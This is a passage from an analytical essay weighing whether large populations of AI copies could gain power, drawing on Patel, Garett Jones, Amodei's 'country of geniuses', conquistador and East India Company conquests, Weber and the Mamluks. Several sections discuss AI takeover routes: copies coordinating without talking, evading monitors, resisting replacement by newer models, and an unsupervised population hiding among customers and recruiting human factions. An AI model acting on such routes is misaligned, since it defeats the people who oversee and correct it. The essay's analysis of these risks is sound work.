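Patel argues that copying would remove the principal–agent problem inside the firm, where employees pursue their own ends instead of their employer's. But he expects the same problem to get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes firms that keep a human board but have effectively no human managers. Such a board could formally dismiss its AI managers, but it would have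 nobody else to ask how the company worked.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Patel concludes that automated firms will beat everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking the world. A commenter on Patel's site replied that outcompeting and outthinking are much the same, since Amazon beats its rivals by thinking very hard about its supply chain. That seems right about how firms win, but what they win through normal competition is customers and money, under laws that somebody else enforces. A government can tax the winner or break it up, if it is still strong enough.

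### Does intelligence matter more for groups?

Patel supports his view with the work of Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) had already suggested, half-jokingly, that the earlier essay owed something to Jones.

In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), Jones reports that a person who scores 15 IQ points higher than a compatriot earns about 15% more, while a country whose average is 15 points higher is about 150% more productive. Between six and seven successive rises of 15% compound to 150%, which fits Jones's estimate, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hive Mind*, that IQ matters about six times more for nations than for individuals.

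Jones thinks the gap arises because clever people benefit their neighbours. They cooperate more, tend to support policies that help markets work, and save more, which pays for machines that others use. Also, some products are ruined if anyone makes a mistake. If ten workers each do their step correctly 90% of the time, only 35% of the products work. If each gets it right 95% of the time, 60% work, so a small improvement in each worker raises the group's output by about 70%.

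Much of Jones's country-level evidence uses very poor data: national IQ estimates that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled with co-authors. In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, says the estimates have "absolutely no scientific merit". She says some national samples contain too many children or rural people. Jelte Wicherts, a statistician who examined the African figures, found that Lynn chose studies unsystematically and in line with his own expectations. Lynn called himself a "scientific racist", and his university withdrew his emeritus title.

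Journals have begun to act on the criticism. The retracted papers include a 2010 paper on infectious disease that Jones cites as an example of how researchers use the data (Retraction Watch, *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’*, 2024). The journal Heliyon attached a note to a paper on corruption by Gaygısız and Lajunen (2023), stating that the paper's IQ analysis was no longer considered valid.

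School tests provide better evidence. *Education, knowledge capital, and economic growth* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2020) used international mathematics and science scores from 50 countries. Between 1960 and 2000, a country whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster, enough to make it more than twice as rich as an otherwise similar country after forty years. Controlling for trade openness and property rights reduced the effect by about a third.

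It is harder to establish whether the skills caused the growth. Hanushek and Woessmann looked at immigrants working in the United States, who all face the same economy. Those from high-scoring countries earned more, but only if they had gone to school there, which suggests that the skills themselves matter. But Hanushek and Dennis Kimko had warned in an earlier study that such comparisons seem to overstate the effect, as Jones acknowledges in *Hive Mind*. The economist Bryan Caplan raises a different objection in *A Swarm of Thoughts on Hive Mind*, on the blog Bet On It, arguing that ability predicts job performance better than it predicts pay, perhaps because employers within a country keep pay more equal than performance. If so, Jones's comparison understates how much ability matters for individuals.

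Experiments have tested the claim about cooperation more directly. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) sorted people into groups by test score and had them play games in pairs. In one game, each player got 48 points a round if both cooperated and 25 if neither did, but a player who betrayed a cooperative partner got 50 and left the partner with 12. Over many rounds, the higher-scoring groups cooperated more. But in a later experiment by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, telling players each other's scores reduced cooperation in this kind of game, because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less.

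Patel is therefore probably right that ability does more for a group than individual wages suggest, though nobody knows how much more. The finding applies only partly to AI, because copies of a model don't save for retirement or vote for free trade. But their quality is fairly even, which helps when one weak worker could ruin a product, unless all the copies fail at the same step.

Patel's historical example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. Patel argues that Britain built a global empire partly because it had many people like him. The dates don't fit perfectly, since Britain's conquest of Bengal began in 1757, fourteen years before Trevithick was born. Even where engineers made Britain stronger, landowners and merchants in Parliament decided how to use that strength. Mill owners later gained political influence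 too, but they owned the engines. A population of AIs with Trevithick's talent could make a country or a company enormously powerful and still have no say in what it did.

### Amodei's country without territory

Amodei first wrote about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in 2024. In his January 2026 essay, he asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. Fifty million is roughly the population of South Korea. On the estimate based on memory chips, one leading company could not run that many copies by the end of 2027, though the whole industry might be able to.

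He lists several dangers. The country might have hostile aims. It might follow instructions, like a country of mercenaries, and terrorists could hire or manipulate it. A dictator or a company might have built it to seize power. Even a peaceful country could put huge numbers of people elsewhere out of work. These dangers have little in common except the size and talent of the population, so calling AI a country doesn't settle whose orders it would follow.

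Amodei thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He answers the objection that it would have no bodies by saying it could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the design of robots. He adds that people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met.

A real country has land, farms and an army, and its neighbours can't shut it down by ending a contract. Amodei's country would live on rented computers and depend on foreigners for its electricity. Its citizens would mostly exist for one task at a time. The comparison is useful for showing how much a large population of geniuses could do once it was independent. But the main dispute is whether AI could become independent, and the word "country" makes it easy to assume that it already has.

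### Small forces that conquered large populations

Small armies have conquered large empires, so numbers alone do not bring power. In 2020 Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, looked at three such cases from the early sixteenth century and argued that a small advantage can sometimes be enough for conquest.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants and ruled an empire of several million. Cortés took its emperor hostage and governed through him for a time. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

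Kokotajlo attributes these victories partly to better weapons and ships, and partly to experience. The Spaniards and Portuguese had seen earlier conquests and knew which tricks worked. He denies that he picked unusual successes, and writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures. But some of their expeditions failed terribly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cuba's governor had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico.

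Disease also helped. Smallpox killed a huge number of people in Mexico before the final battle, and an epidemic had already killed the Inca emperor and led to a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Albuquerque had no such help, but he was trying to capture ports, not whole empires.

Above all, the small forces were usually larger than they look. In his final attack on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from cities that hated Aztec rule. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

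The East India Company did much the same in India, and its history is also a warning about Patel's "normal capitalist ways". It began in 1600 as a trading company. At Plassey in 1757, its commander Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against roughly 50,000 who served the ruler of Bengal. Clive won largely because Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, had secretly agreed to hold his troops back in return for the throne. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The company used the money to hire more soldiers, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000, mostly Indians.

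The East India Company's shareholders in London had the problem Patel predicts for automated firms. Letters between London and India took months, and Clive and other employees made private fortunes that the directors could hardly keep track of. The company's soldiers were also a danger. Most of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over its rule in India the next year.

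These cases weaken the claim that a million copies would be powerful by number alone, since the Aztecs had numbers and still lost. They also weaken arguments that rely on Patel's point about authority, because the conquerors didn't need most people to accept them, only enough people who disliked somebody else more. Kokotajlo imagines AI doing something similar, with one human faction defeating other people by following its AI advisers and ending up under the advisers' control. People could also exploit divisions between AIs from rival developers, although that would be harder if the AIs understood the situation better than the people did.

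### A civil service with a ruler on top

A civil service is the closest match to what many companies and governments want from AI, because it does an enormous amount of work in somebody else's name. The German sociologist Max Weber, whose main work on the subject appeared in 1922, described a politician facing trained officials as an amateur facing experts. Officials know the files and procedures, and they protect that advantage by keeping secrets. Weber thought this made a fully developed bureaucracy very powerful, whether it served a king or an elected parliament.

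Weber did not think that being indispensable was enough to give officials power. If it were, he wrote, slaves would have held power in societies that depended on their labour. He also noticed that a bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who controls its top posts. An occupying army can replace a few senior officials and keep the rest in their jobs.

An AI civil service would increase the ruler's disadvantage. Its copies could have read every file, while a minister reads a few summaries a day. On Weber's account, that would give the AI great influence over the minister's decisions. It would not by itself let the AI replace the minister. Whoever took control of the model would gain the whole workforce at once, without even having to replace the top officials.

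In Egypt, slave soldiers took power. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea and trained them as elite soldiers, called Mamluks. Rulers liked such troops because the boys had no local families or allies and depended on their master. Al-Salih died in 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and his Mamluks helped to defeat the invaders. His son and successor, Turanshah, began giving important posts to his own followers. The Mamluks killed him in 1250, and within months one of them was sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

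The comparison with AI is fairly close because the Mamluks' owner chose the recruits, controlled their training and wanted them to have no other loyalties. The training seems to have worked while al-Salih was alive, but the soldiers were loyal to him and to each other, not to his heir. An AI trained to serve one president might likewise treat the next president as an intruder, or resist being replaced by a newer model. The Mamluks were able to kill the sultan they resented because they were the best soldiers in the country, and a model that only drafts letters doesn't have that power.

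### Why most officials and soldiers obey

The Mamluks are famous because their case is unusual. In 1945 British voters replaced Winston Churchill's government with Clement Attlee's, and officials who had served Churchill helped Attlee nationalise the coal mines and railways. In 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the forces fighting in Korea. MacArthur was much more popular than Truman, but he gave up his command and flew home to make speeches.

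Officials have salaries, pensions and families to lose. Most also believe that obeying the lawful government is part of the job. Their departments compete, so the finance ministry is willing to tell the prime minister what the defence ministry is doing wrong. A general who plans a coup doesn't know which colonels will join and which will report him. Governments often keep a second armed force, such as a national guard, to make him even less certain.

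Several of these safeguards would be weaker with AI. A model has no pension to lose, and if all the departments used the same model, the prime minister would no longer benefit from their rivalry. Copies with identical weights could also guess what the others would do without discussing it, as the agents did when most of them gave their work the same name. That would remove much of the uncertainty that stops a human plotter.

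Training would have to replace these safeguards, and in some ways it could work better. A developer can test a model in thousands of simulated coups before giving it a job, and monitors can read what every copy writes as it works, neither of which a minister can do with officials. But a monitor can misinterpret the activity it reviews, as Anthropic's did when it missed the Mythos 5 attack, and if training fails in one copy, it has probably failed in all of them. A government could recover some of the lost protection by using models from different developers and having them check each other.

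### Four kinds of AI population

The checklist gives different results for different arrangements, even if every copy has the same ability. The table shows how far each arrangement avoids the limits that apply to a human adviser.

| Limit | One chat assistant | Supervised agent team | Workforce serving one person | Unsupervised population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body | Remains | Lifted | Lifted | Lifted |
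| One pace | Partly lifted | Lifted until a person must approve | Mostly lifted | Mostly lifted |
| Skills that take years to teach | Mostly lifted | Mostly lifted | Mostly lifted | Lifted only if copies can save or train on lessons |
| Other people's labour | Remains | Lifted for much office work | Lifted for much office work | Remains for chips, power and repairs |
| Other people's consent | Remains | Remains | Needed from fewer people | Needed wherever access can't replace it |

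A single chat assistant is much like a human adviser. It may know more law than a baker's solicitor, but it can't sign the baker's lease, and she can end the conversation, so she holds the power in that exchange. If millions of people rely on the same assistant, however, a small bias in its answers could shift an election, and the company that trains it would have an influence that can't be seen in any single conversation.

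**A company's supervised agent team.** Suppose the shipping company's 200 agents each finish six documents a day, and one lawyer can properly check 30. The company needs 40 lawyers to read all 1,200. If it employs four, nine in ten documents go out unread. The directors still hold the power, since they own the accounts and can stop the agents, but they exercise it over less and less of the work. The agents gain influence because their work goes unchecked, even though nobody has given them authority.

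**A large workforce serving one ambitious person.** At the earlier estimates of $1.50 to $7.50 an hour, 100,000 agents working around the clock would cost between about $1.3 and $6.6 billion a year. A few very rich people and most governments could pay that. The agents could write propaganda, look for blackmail material and run front companies without a clerk who might go to the police. The person in charge would hold the power, as long as the chip owners, the developer and enough armed people went along with it. The head of a company that owns both the model and the chips would need to persuade fewer of them. LeCun's comparison holds for the agents, since they still take orders, but their obedience does very little to protect everyone else. The person in charge would also face the Mamluk problem, with no practical way to check what 100,000 loyal agents were doing.

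**An unsupervised population with a shared aim.** The adviser comparison fits this case worst, because there is no ruler to advise. The copies would be more like the East India Company's men, far from anyone who could control them and looking for local allies. In late 2026 people would still hold the decisive power if they noticed in time, because they run the power stations and can replace the chips or refuse to. The population would have to hide among ordinary customers, pay people who didn't know whom they worked for, or find a faction that wanted its help. If it could run and defend its own computers, it would hold that power itself, but the break-ins of 2026 came nowhere near this.
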